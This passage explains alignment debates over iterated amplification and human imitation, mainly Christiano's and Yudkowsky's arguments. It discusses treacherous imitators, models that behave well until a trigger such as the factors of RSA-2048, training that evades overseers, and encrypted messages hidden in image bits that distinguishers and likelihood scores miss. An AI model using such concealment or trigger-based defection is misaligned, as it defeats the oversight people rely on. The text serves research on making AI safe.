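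The narrower claim is correct, and it refutes the idea that human text sets a ceiling on a model's ability, but it does not establish that a model which imitates H well must have passed human level. Kulveit observed that we can infer very little about what a model will actually learn from what the training score would reward in principle. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but they do not learn to do it. A good hash function likewise gives a model particularly little incentive to learn to reverse it, since the model gets no credit for nearly succeeding.

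Christiano used a version of rock paper scissors to explain the problem. Each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. To play perfectly, a player would have to break the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games is unremarkable. Christiano thought it was probably much easier to match GPT-4 at its task than to match a human at a human's task. He also expected prediction to make models much smarter than humans in the limit, but thought AI would transform the world well before that.

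Yudkowsky argued that GPTs learn to predict people's mistakes, and that predicting a mistake takes more insight than making it. Kulveit divided mistakes into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to run the process that causes it, and then the predictor needs little more than the person's own way of thinking. Nobody can predict a truly random mistake, so an exact imitator only has to make such mistakes at the right rate.

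A commenter called titotal gave a chess example similar to Yudkowsky's Shusaku example. Suppose developers train an advanced GPT on every human chess game and exclude all games involving computers. According to titotal, the model would learn to predict how Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of his time, would respond to a position, and the chess program Stockfish would still beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replied that this depends on how the games are recorded. If each record states the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could be prompted to continue a game that white wins, and might play at a superhuman level. As in the hash example, the record gives the result before the process that led to it. Developers who want only an imitator could put the result after the moves.

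### Finding the human's program from examples

A neuron-by-neuron copy of H would need only H's abilities, but nobody knows how to make one. Developers have only a limited set of H's answers, and many programs would give those same answers but differ from H on new questions. Finding the right program takes either a vast number of examples or a good idea of what kind of thing H is. This difficulty is the strongest part of Yudkowsky's argument, and it does not depend on whether the finished copy would be superhuman.

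The learner is also a neural network rather than a brain, so the smallest network that matches H's probabilities might be much larger than one that does H's job equally well in its own way. The extra size corresponds to the person's pencil and paper. Nobody in the debate estimated how large the difference would be.

The superhuman ability that imitation requires may also be very uneven. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu asked habryka whether a language model trained on human data would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output began to mirror human output successfully. Habryka strongly predicted that the model would develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, such as remembering far more facts than any person, predicting text far better and writing code much faster. None of these amounts to superhuman long-term planning or deception, which would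 matter more for Yudkowsky's worry.

Much of his argument about delay still holds. A learner that could learn something as complicated as a person from examples could presumably learn many other complicated things, and a less careful team could use it to train a system by reward. Exact imitation is also a far stricter standard than competence, so developers are likely to have powerful systems before exact copies of anyone.

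The circular requirement needs a further assumption. Yudkowsky described the learner as an untrusted superintelligence, which suggests a system that has its own plans and could choose to imitate badly. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its loss, and it has no plans however much computing power it uses. Any danger lies in the network it produces. That network might contain a powerful reasoner that works out what H would do, or it might mostly carry out H's own way of thinking, using more computation. Yudkowsky allowed for the second possibility when he wrote that the AI would be capable of powerful engineering unless it could somehow simulate humans doing such engineering without having the ability itself. He evidently thought this unlikely, but the difficulty of exact imitation does not rule it out.

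He also pointed out that imitating H is only the first step, because each later model has to imitate an amplified system. After enough rounds, an exact imitator of that system would have superhuman abilities, whatever it was made of. Iterated amplification is meant to reach such abilities eventually, with a more capable overseer at each round. The circularity is a problem mainly at the start, when the developers can check the imitator only with H and a weak model.

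## Christiano's reply that imperfect imitation can be harmless

Christiano did not think exact imitation was plausible, so he needed another answer to the X-and-only-X problem. His approach required only that the imitators be benign, and he expected them to "mess up all over the place". He wanted to train them so that they could be much less intelligent than H without being less trustworthy.

Christiano would keep a careless imitator of H and reject a treacherous one, even if the treacherous one agreed with H far more often. Suppose H reviews a computer network's log files for signs of a break-in. The careless imitator misses a third of the suspicious lines and flags many innocent ones, but its mistakes serve no purpose. The treacherous imitator misses only one suspicious line in ten thousand, but the missed line always shows the imitator copying itself to another machine.

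In February 2018, shortly before the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano had called these malign and benign failures. In a benign failure, a system performs badly in a situation it cannot handle. Like human incompetence, this can still be disastrous if the stakes are high or an attacker takes advantage. Christiano thought developers could not eliminate benign failures in the worst case and did not need to. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to a goal nobody intended.

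He admitted that the boundary is not always sharp. A system might predict H's preferences and then search all possible plans for the one that best satisfies them. Even a small error in the prediction becomes dangerous, because the search selects plans that exploit it. Incompetence is therefore harmless only if the system does not use its mistaken predictions to guide a powerful search.

### The induction

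Christiano argues by something like mathematical induction that the whole scheme stays safe. Suppose A[3] is benign. If combining H with many copies of A[3] introduces no harmful optimisation, Amplify(H, A[3]) is benign too. This combined system then oversees the training of A[4], which is less capable than its overseer. If the overseer can make sure that A[4] is benign, A[4] becomes the next helper and the argument repeats.

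The induction needs a benign starting model, a safe way to combine models, and a safe way to train each new one. For the training step, Christiano relied on informed oversight and on what he called reliability, meaning that a model never fails malignly, even on inputs that did not appear in training. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

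Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people dealing with an arbitrarily powerful black box would not survive. But he argued that developers can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before anyone tries to build one with an IQ of 200. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so the most capable trusted system never has to be far behind the one in training.

Yudkowsky distrusted this way of crossing a large gap. He compared it to a government in which voters elect representatives slightly smarter than themselves, who elect slightly smarter ones, and so on. He argued that this chain of delegation contributes little, whether or not the designers know how to make politicians less corruptible. Christiano accepted part of this. He thought any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe but very expensive AI directly, which was a good reason to expect amplification to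 be hard.

Christiano still hoped that one solution to alignment would work at every level of ability, just as developers can keep a cryptographic program secure against faster computers by increasing a setting. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment is this kind of problem, and understood Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it is not.

### How a smarter overseer could miss a hidden harm

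An overseer can be more intelligent than a model and still lack information the model has. Suppose a model has to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. The overseer may be a better critic than the model, but it cannot search every book, so it may reward the copied story as good writing.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. A strong agent B, whose goals are described by a function U, oversees a weak agent A and gives it a reward B(y) for each output y. If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot foresee any error in the estimate, then A maximises its reward by doing what B wants. B's greater intelligence does not guarantee that its estimate is efficient. In the story example, A can foresee that B will overrate the copied text.

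Christiano proposed giving the overseer access to the model's thinking. For example, the model could share its weights, the numbers it learned in training, with a second system that produces explanations for the overseer. If the model's internal workings show that the story came from a particular book, the overseer should be able to find that out and lower the reward.

He later described the ideal overseer as "universal", meaning roughly that it knows everything the model has learned. Suppose the overseer rewards each action a with its best estimate of the action's value, r(a) = E[U(a)]. During training, the model chooses a₁ over a₂ because r(a₁) is higher. If people have good reason to trust the overseer's beliefs over both the model's and their own, they should also expect a₁ to be better. The argument fails if the model has learned something about a₁ that the overseer does not know.

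An overseer of this kind would only have to find the facts the model is using, not understand everything inside it, but even that could be difficult. Training might, in effect, search for ways to betray the overseer and leave only the results in the network, as a fixed table of responses. Nothing in the finished model would then correspond to a plan or a belief about betrayal. To catch this, the overseer would have to follow the entire training process as well as examine the finished model.

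### Searching for the worst case

Even a perfect judge of the model's actions in training could miss a danger that appears later. For example, a model might behave perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published product of two large primes that nobody has factored, and then act against its operators. Ordinary training examples would not reveal this because they would not contain the factors.

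*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which develops Christiano's ideas, requires the model in such cases to always behave acceptably and to perform well on average. This is much less demanding than matching H on every input. Christiano hoped that a model could stay well away from anything irreversible without becoming much worse at its work. He proposed three ways to test and train for this.

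One technique is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail and the developers train the model on them. Christiano explained its weakness by assuming that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A day of searching then reveals sixteen failures, and a year only twenty-four. The real world is far more complicated than any test and will eventually produce failures that the developers missed.

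The adversary can do better if it can describe inputs instead of producing them in full. For example, it could describe a situation in which the model sees the factors of RSA-2048 and examine how the model would respond, without finding the factors. The developers would have to limit these descriptions, since no model can behave acceptably in "a situation in which the model has killed everyone".

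The 2022 paper *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* tested the basic method on a language task. The researchers trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, and built a tool to help people find examples it misclassified. Training on those examples roughly doubled the time people needed to find another failure. One reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and suspected the first doubling was the easiest.

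That result is discouraging for anyone who wants a system that never makes a mistake, but Christiano only needs one that avoids malign failures. The classifier's errors were mostly the kind he was willing to tolerate, since it had no plan to let injuries through. Malign failures may be more distinctive and so easier to find, but a model with a hidden aim could try to avoid detection, which the classifier did not do. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview about the project, Ziegler credited Christiano with separating the problem of judging actions from the problem of preventing catastrophes, and the experiment addressed only the second.

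Another technique is verification, which means proving that no input will make the model behave badly. Such proofs are extremely hard for large networks, and developers must first define "badly" precisely. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition. Developers could then verify a fast model against the slow one and use amplification to extend that trust from each round to the next. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that a proof might have to query the slow model far more often than training does. Christiano thought the overhead could be modest if the property was easy for a model to satisfy.

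The remaining technique is transparency, looking inside the model to see why it acts as it does. Christiano illustrated this by imagining aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that humans always work faithfully. If they could read human minds, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape.

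Christiano thought this technique suits malign failures because gradient descent develops only the parts of a network that affect its performance in training. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it has to use parts that were active during training, even if they produce harm only later. Inspectors could therefore look for trouble while the model works on ordinary examples. He called this whole argument extremely subtle and warned that it was easy to get wrong.

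A commenter asked about a model that uses 99% of its thinking to be helpful and a well-hidden 1% to check whether it is still in training. Christiano replied that an adversary sharing the model's weights might use that same 1% to work out which situations would trigger a betrayal. The adversary's task could also be easier than the model's, because it might only have to find an input that makes the model think something suspicious, rather than one that makes it cause a disaster.

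If developers keep responding to such discoveries by training away every bad thought they can see, they may be left with the ones they cannot see. Christiano thought a team with any doubts about its methods should treat one visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Shah at first saw no reason to expect a guarantee from any of the three techniques. He became much more hopeful after Christiano explained that the techniques were meant to support one another and that the overseer, not an unaided person, would use them. He still thought it would be hard to confirm that adversarial training had found every malign failure, since a model that had behaved well in every case so far could still fail on a trigger like RSA-2048.

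### Why the overseer's mistakes still matter

The careless imitator of the log reviewer was harmless because it only reviewed logs. But in iterated amplification, each imitator also helps oversee the next one. If A[3] misses a third of the warning signs inside A[4], it may let a malign model through. Christiano's claim that imitators can make mistakes safely therefore holds only if H and the copies are together competent enough to check their successor.

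A commenter raised a version of this problem. An overseer that is benign and performs well on average might still do badly at one task, checking the model that the developers have just trained. Christiano answered that the developers would give the overseer that task repeatedly, perhaps as half of all its work, so an overseer that often failed at it would not be performing well on average.

Christiano explained that if each test has a 10% chance of missing a problem, then 10% of the tests fail, not that the tested model will behave malignly 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, three of them would all miss the problem only once in a thousand times. He hoped to use this to get a guarantee about the worst case from a system that is usually right.

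The calculation depends on the overseer's errors being independent across tests. An overseer that does not understand a certain kind of deception will miss it on every test for the same reason. Christiano acknowledged that his argument assumes the task is within the overseer's abilities, and he regarded making the task "not too hard" as the main purpose of work on reliability.

Yudkowsky expected training to leave "weird squiggles," his term for inputs that look ordinary but make the model behave in unintended ways, a weakness image classifiers already had. Christiano replied that he was only trying to keep the model well away from catastrophe, not to make it match a complicated pattern exactly, and that developers could retrain it on the strange inputs it encountered. Another commenter doubted that avoiding catastrophe could be separated from the rest of the work. An AI helping to prevent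 a nuclear war could make many small decisions that are wrong in the same way, even if none of them looks catastrophic on its own.

### Assistants that help people correct them

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano gave another reason to think that imitators need not be exact. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep control of it. When its overseer presses the off button, such an assistant switches itself off simply because the overseer wants it to.

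A model can predict that a person wants the off switch to work, or does not want to be deceived, without detailed information about that person's values. Christiano argued that it is easier to recognise whether a plan would mislead somebody than to invent a cleverly misleading plan. A model intelligent enough to deceive its overseer should therefore be able to predict that the overseer would object.

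Corrigibility can also make errors shrink. Suppose A[4]'s estimate of how H weighs cost against safety in a transit system is slightly wrong. If A[4] simply acted on that estimate, it might pass the error on to its successors. A corrigible A[4] would help H find the error, because H would want it fixed. Christiano described a "broad basin of attraction", in which any model that starts close enough to being corrigible tends to become more so. He compared the succession of models to a walk along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep is harmless, rather than along a balance beam.

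In a discussion of Yudkowsky's objections, a commenter tested this idea by imagining humans as assistants to aliens and asking whether the aliens could train people to help substantially without causing a catastrophe. Christiano thought they could. The commenter at first doubted it, because people would have to learn a huge number of details about alien life. The commenter later became more optimistic, reasoning that there are not many ways to destroy a civilisation and most are easy to recognise, so an assistant could get many details wrong and still avoid catastrophe.

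Yudkowsky thought that deference does not come naturally to a capable mind. He compared a deferential superintelligence to one that believes 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). A superintelligence could in principle hold this belief and reason well about everything else, but developers would struggle to train the belief into it with examples, because almost everything else it learned would count against it. A later commenter pointed out that the comparison is imperfect, because better reasoning exposes a factual error but does not have to remove a wish to help people without taking over from them.

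Christiano also replied that he was not assuming that a model that is corrigible in one situation would remain corrigible in another. He wanted to know how much larger a model would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input while still doing its job well. But developers would then have to check every input, which brings back the worst-case problem. *Corrigibility* concedes that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against failures of reliability.

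*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay from December 2025, describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand what is wrong and fix it. The model needs to be corrigible because an agent that isn't would generally have an incentive to interfere with this process. On this reading, progress towards safety depends on whether the engineers understand the problems they find, and does not happen by itself. The basin picture also assumes that each model differs only slightly from the last. A change of architecture between A[4] and A[5] could put the new model outside the basin.

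### Imitation or oversight?

By accepting imperfect imitation, Christiano gives up the protection that an exact copy would offer against harms nobody can recognise. If A[4] differs from its target in some unknown way, its safety depends on whether the overseer can recognise the harmful differences. The scheme still trains models by imitation but relies on oversight to make them safe.

Imitation remains useful because a model that learns from demonstrations is given a good answer to every question, so it does not have to try outputs at random until one earns a reward. The demonstrations also come from a trusted system, but developers still have to examine the trained network, since it could reproduce the demonstrations for reasons the developers did not intend.

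Yudkowsky thought this required too much. He argued that if developers can inspect each step of a model's reasoning and tell whether the steps add up to an intelligent and trustworthy system, they have already solved alignment and could use that knowledge to build such a system directly. Christiano answered that developers might be able to tell which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective. Training could find the effective ones, while oversight rejected any that were unsafe.

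Christiano's reply is reasonable, and it removes the impossible requirement of a superhuman imitation of H. But it depends on solving two other problems, both unsolved when he wrote. He called both hard, saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either, and pointed out that other approaches to alignment would face them too.

### Is the first round safe?

In a 2017 Facebook conversation, Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, tried to reconstruct how Yudkowsky would answer the point about IQs of 199 and 200. In this reconstruction, Yudkowsky agrees that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building the next one, but thinks developers are unlikely ever to have it. The induction fails at its first case, because producing any aligned AI, even a very unintelligent one, would take a powerful learner, and a learner that powerful could already produce dangerous optimisers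 inside the network.

Yudkowsky later argued similarly that a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years. If the first model has to be better than gradient descent at building trustworthy successors, it must already be very intelligent, and the developers would have only gradient descent to make it safe.

This wrongly describes A[1] as designing A[2]. Christiano said he was practically always discussing cases in which gradient descent does the optimising. A[1] only has to answer small questions that help H supply examples and check the result, so it can be far less capable than an AI researcher.

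In the Facebook conversation, Christiano said that the first step used an AI below human level, similar to existing ones. He argued that anyone who thought this step impossible should therefore be willing to say what current systems could not do. Shlegeris, still speaking for Yudkowsky, predicted that current systems would not help much in amplification. He said that neural networks would first need additions such as attention, memory and hierarchical planning, and that these would bring in the dangerous optimisers.

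Christiano thought that breaking a question into pieces was a relatively easy case that existing models could probably manage. He also cited the success of AlphaGo Zero, but the rules of Go supplied that program's goal, so its success does not show that a system would keep good intentions through repeated rounds of amplification.

Language models now use attention, and they can break a question into parts and answer many of them. The prediction that neural networks would need more than they had in 2017 was at least partly right, but a model can now be useful in amplification without being superhuman at everything. The warning about dangerous optimisers is harder to judge, because we can't infer how a model produces its answers from its usefulness.

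The first round also has the weakest overseer. Christiano suggested making the overseer's task easier by limiting the questions to a narrow range, training a weaker model, or replacing the human with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules. Each of these changes makes A[1] easier to check but less like H, and the developers still need A[1] to be capable enough to help check A[2].

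## Which differences from the human are harmless

To check A[1], an overseer has to know which differences from H to allow. Developers might choose a measure of how far A[1] is from H and require the distance to be small. Yudkowsky thought that the protection an exact copy offers could disappear quickly or barely weaken, depending on the measure. He gave three examples of imitators that one could call close to Christiano.

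### Three ways of being close

One imitator produces raw output close to H's. Suppose the output is a photograph, stored as numbers from 0 to 255 for the red, green and blue in each pixel. The Euclidean distance between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Keeping this distance small stops the imitator from sending a photograph of a dog when H would have sent one of a cat. But the imitator can still change any number by 1, which nobody would notice. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million numbers, so the imitator could hide the text of a short novel in it at one bit per number.

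Tiny changes can also affect any machine that uses the output. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes a picture that an image classifier correctly labelled a panda with 57% confidence. After researchers altered the picture slightly, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. A single wrong character in a computer program can open a security hole. Yudkowsky expected being this close to the original to lose its value very fast if something intelligent was choosing the changes.

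Another imitator behaves exactly like Christiano except that it is 5 IQ points less intelligent. If developers knew for certain that this was the only difference, Yudkowsky would consider that knowledge a pretty good guarantee against a cube solver with a hidden transmitter. This imitator might write a slower solver, but it would have no more reason to add a transmitter than Christiano would. Its program might share no lines with the one Christiano would have written, and so be much further from his in raw output than a copy of his program with one malicious character.

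This is roughly the kind of imitator Christiano wants, but nobody has a way to tell from outputs whether an imitator is "the same person, slightly less intelligent", because that phrase describes the mind that produced them. Yudkowsky only supposed that developers could know whether an imitator fits the description.

The last imitator passes a Turing test, so a human judge cannot tell it from a person. Yudkowsky thought this gave no protection against the X-and-only-X problem, because the test rules out only harms the judge can detect. For the same reason, he did not think people could make an untrusted superintelligence safe by reading its outputs before anyone used them.

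### A robot that cannot stack quickly

Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* gives an example in which measuring approximate imitation by comparing probabilities selects a useless imitator. This measure seems natural because exact imitation means matching the human's probabilities.

A human is training a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the human stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can also knock them over in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failures. What should it do to imitate the human as closely as possible?

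Two common measures give an answer. For probability distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a)),

where the sum is over all outcomes a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The order of P and Q matters. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between P(a) and Q(a). It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common.

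If the robot always fails, KL(robot‖human) is 1 × ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, and the total variation is ½(0.95 + 0.95) = 0.95. If the robot always stacks slowly, it does something the human never does, so KL(robot‖human) is infinite and the total variation is 1. KL(human‖robot) is infinite in both cases, because the human usually stacks quickly, which the robot cannot do.

The table adds a robot that stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in 5%. It also adds two more measures. One is the chance that the human and the robot get the same result in a pair of independent trials. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.

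| Measure | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(robot‖human), in nats | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
| KL(human‖robot), in nats | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, in nats | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Chance of the same result | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |

None of these measures gives a robot that stacks the blocks a better score than one that fails every time. The two can tie under total variation and KL(human‖robot), and the robot that fails every time scores better under all the others. Even the tie in KL(human‖robot), the quantity that log loss penalises, disappears if the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of stacking quickly. The divergence is then finite, and it is smallest when the robot fails in all the remaining trials.

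Christiano pointed out that the human never shows the behaviour we want, which is stacking the blocks successfully and slowly. These measures treat "stacked in 3 seconds", "stacked in 10 seconds" and "collapsed" as three different labels, so a slow success counts as no more similar to a quick success than to a collapse.

Developers could add that information by using a Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that outcomes must move to turn one mix of outcomes into another. Suppose that a quick stack is at a distance of 1 from a slow one, and any finished stack is at a distance of 10 from a collapse. The robot that always fails is then at a distance of 9.5 from the human, and the one that always stacks slowly is at 1.45. The closest robot, at 0.95, stacks slowly in 95% of trials and deliberately knocks the blocks over in the rest. This is much better, although a developer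 would prefer no deliberate failures. But the developer had to supply the distances between outcomes, and nobody has a good list of distances between written answers.

When an imitator cannot match its target, how it fails depends on which measure of the difference between them it is trained to minimise. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who steers left around an obstacle on some runs and right on others, and a learner that can only produce steering angles clustered around a single value. Ordinary imitation training minimises KL(human‖learner), which is infinite if the learner gives no probability to something the human does. The learner's steering angles therefore spread over both left and right, centred on the angle between them, and it drives into the obstacle. Minimising KL(learner‖human) instead keeps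 the learner to one side, because the human never drives straight ahead.

KL(learner‖human) strongly discourages anything the human never does, including hitting an obstacle and stacking blocks slowly, so it makes the car safe but the block-stacking robot useless. It is also harder to minimise than log loss. Recordings of the human are enough to estimate log loss, but KL(learner‖human) requires the human's probabilities for whatever the learner does. Ke and colleagues get these most directly by asking the expert about situations the learner has reached.

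Christiano was mainly thinking of imitating an amplified system, which outgrows any fixed model after enough rounds. A robot might also fail to match a human who operates it by remote control, because it has seen too few examples or because training stopped improving too early. The human could compensate by stacking slowly too, which is the idea behind Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. Christiano's most obvious alternative was to return to maximisation, for example by having a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, which would give the slow stack a good score. He considered this approach sensible and the only response that anyone really understood, but it brings back the problems of training on reward.

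### A small distance can hide a rare disaster

The block-stacking robot is very different from the human by every measure, but an imitator can be very close to the human and still be dangerous. Suppose that on a given question H would destroy a company's backups with probability 10⁻¹², and an imitator would do so with probability 10⁻³ but otherwise behave the same. The total variation distance between them is just under 0.001, so no test based on a single output could tell them apart much better than chance. In a tree of a million workers, exact copies of H would destroy the backups about once per million questions, while the imitators would do so about a thousand times per question.

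KL(human‖imitator) is also only about 0.001 nats. KL(imitator‖human) is about twenty times larger, at 0.02 nats, because it multiplies the imitator's probability by the logarithm of a billion-to-one ratio. Cohen and colleagues prefer this direction for safety because it can be high when an act is rare for the trusted person but not for the imitator, even if simpler distances stay small. They say that total variation behaves much worse. If developers let a reward-trained agent depart from a perfect imitator by a total variation of 0.01, the agent can carry out any plan one time in a hundred. But 0.02 nats is also small, so even a limit on KL(imitator‖human) has to be extremely tight.

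*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models to give varied outputs, uses Pinsker's inequality to turn the KL divergence between two distributions into a limit on how much any outcome's probability can differ between them. For a divergence of δ nats, the limit is √(δ/2), so 0.001 nats gives a limit of about 0.022. This helps ensure that a model keeps producing every common kind of picture, but it is too loose to ensure that a probability stays near 10⁻¹².

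Some differences in probability matter much more than others of the same size. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) argue that we should worry much less when an event's probability rises from 1% to 2% than when it rises from 10⁻⁹ to 1%. People keep the chance of devastating events well below 1%, and if a person never does something, there may be an arbitrarily good reason.

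They designed an imitator around this idea. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do. They proved that an event that is sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. In a simulated travel agency where clients leave if the restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes, no client left in any of twenty runs.

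The theorem is weaker than this suggests. Once the person's probability is small enough, squaring it lowers the upper bound on the imitator's probability by only a factor of about eight. The proof also assumes realizability, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is unrealistic in many settings.

A simpler condition would keep most of the protection of an exact copy. Suppose that for every input x and output a,

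P_I(a | x) ≤ k × P_H(a | x),

where I is the imitator and k is a fixed number such as 2. The imitator's chance of producing something harmful is then at most k times H's, even if nobody can recognise the harmful outputs. An act with a probability of 10⁻¹² cannot rise above 2 × 10⁻¹². The limit has to apply to whole answers, though. If it applies separately to each of 1,000 words, a k of only 1.01 allows the ratio for the whole answer to reach about 21,000.

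The grain-of-truth condition that MIRI considered for a different learning problem looks similar but bounds probabilities in the opposite direction. It requires a learner's initial beliefs to give every hypothesis at least 1/k of its true probability. This keeps the learner from dismissing the truth, but it can still take false hypotheses seriously. An imitator with this property would be able to do everything H does, but it might also do harmful things.

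Limiting P_I to k times P_H would rule out the hidden transmitter, but it would also stop the robot from stacking blocks slowly, because H does neither. A measure that uses only probabilities cannot distinguish a harmless new behavior from a terrible one. Somebody has to judge the outcomes, so Christiano's version of the scheme needs an overseer even when the new model is trained by imitation.

### When errors pass from round to round

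Iterated amplification also makes imitations of systems that already contain imitations. Yudkowsky used D for the degree of imperfection that developers allow. A D-imitation is an imitation of a person within that limit, and a DD-imitation is an equally imperfect imitation of a system built from D-imitations. He wanted to know whether both would reliably keep the goodness of the original people.

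A small KL divergence at each stage does not guarantee a small one overall. In an example based on a proof by Cohen and colleagues, a trusted person never does some act, and an imitator does it one time in a thousand. KL(person‖imitator) is about 0.001 nats. A later model copies the imitator perfectly, so their divergence is zero. But KL(later model‖person) is infinite, because the later model sometimes does the act that the person never does.

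Total variation is better behaved, because the distance from P to R is never more than the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. Suppose H always consults two helpers, and each new model stays within 0.001 of the system it copies on every question. A[1] is then within 0.001 of H. A[2] copies a system containing two of these helpers, each off by up to 0.001, and can add another 0.001, so it is within 0.003 of the ideal tree of three people. In general, A[n] is within (2ⁿ − 1) × 0.001 of its ideal tree. By A[10] this limit is above 1, the largest possible total variation, so it no longer rules anything out.

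This is a worst case, since H might notice some of the errors and many will be harmless, such as an unusual choice of words. But developers cannot rely on a small D in each round to keep A[10] close to the tree.

A rare error also becomes more dangerous if a later process selects for it. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious predictor must assign some probability to acts that the person would never perform, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. Cohen and colleagues show that a reward-trained agent can exploit that probability while staying close to the predictor. If developers use reward to improve an imitator, they may therefore train it to pursue acts that were harmless when it only gave them a small probability.

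### Hidden messages in cat pictures

Developers do not know H's exact probabilities, so they cannot calculate any of these distances directly. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two ways of training an imitator on examples of H's answers.

In adversarial training, as in the GANs described earlier, the imitator scores well by fooling a second system, the distinguisher. With an ideal distinguisher, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It also clearly shows developers when the imitation is poor. For example, if H always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator cannot, the distinguisher only has to check the rows, columns and boxes to tell them apart, which is much easier than solving the puzzle.

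The distinguisher can use only the differences it can find. Taylor and colleagues (2016) point out in MIRI's research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, that a distinguisher that understands grammar but not content will train the imitator to write grammatical nonsense. They ask whether the distinguisher must be smarter than the imitator, and by how much. If the distinguisher is less smart, the imitator may be able to do very inhuman things that are too subtle for the distinguisher to notice.

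A distinguisher may miss a harmful difference even if it is more intelligent than the imitator. Suppose H answers each request with a photograph of a drawing of a cat. The lowest-order bit of each number in the photograph is practically random, and the imitator could replace these bits with a message to somebody outside. Taylor and colleagues consider a message encrypted with the outsider's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message but not to decrypt one. Without the matching private key, the distinguisher has no effective way to tell which photographs contain messages, because the encrypted bits look just as random as those in H's photographs.

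Likelihood scoring is log loss with the sign reversed. The imitator assigns probabilities to possible answers and scores well if it gave H's actual answer a high probability. An imitator that puts a message in the lowest-order bits of every photograph assigns almost no probability to the bits that appear in H's photographs, so it scores very badly. Encrypting the message does not help, because the penalty applies whether or not anyone notices the message. Arbital therefore lists "no steganography problem" (steganography is hiding a message inside something innocent) as the advantage of this method.

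One disadvantage of requiring an imitator to assign probabilities to H's answers is that this can be hard even when producing an answer is easy, as with the post that gives a hash before its string. Developers therefore can't be sure that an efficient imitator will assign good probabilities. Adversarial training only requires the imitator to produce an answer.

The other disadvantage of a likelihood score is that it does not show how bad the imitator is in absolute terms. Suppose H photographs each completed Sudoku. Most of the loss comes from details that nobody could predict, such as the grain of the paper and the exact shape of the handwriting. A model that fills in 51 empty squares at random loses about 112 nats more than one that solves the puzzle, but this is a tiny part of the total loss for a large photograph. The developers do not know the lowest total that any model could reach,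 so they could not tell from the score that the digits were wrong, which the distinguisher would have detected immediately.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives a more extreme example, a mixture that draws from an excellent model of some pictures 1% of the time and produces pure noise the other 99%. The mixture still gives every real picture at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its loss is at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, higher. Scores for different models can vary by thousands of nats even on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so the mixture may score better than a model whose pictures are far more convincing.

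The same arithmetic shows that likelihood scoring gives only limited protection against hidden messages. An imitator that hides an encrypted message in 99% of its cat pictures also loses no more than 4.61 nats per picture. If it hides one in every thousand pictures, it loses about 0.001 nats per picture. Likelihood scoring still pushes the imitator towards sending fewer messages, which adversarial training may not do at all, but developers can't conclude from a good score that the messages have stopped.

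The two methods partly complement each other. A distinguisher catches obvious failures that a likelihood score can miss, and likelihood scoring discourages frequent messages that a distinguisher cannot decode, but neither method catches a message that is both rare and encrypted.

### Is passing a Turing test evidence of alignment?

*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) uses "behavioral alignment" for a machine that behaves indistinguishably from a human. Value alignment can be seen as a special case limited to moral behaviour, and earlier writers had proposed a Moral Turing Test for it. In the ordinary version of the test, the judge has a few minutes of conversation, which may reveal rudeness or cruelty but not what the machine would do with access to a company's backups.

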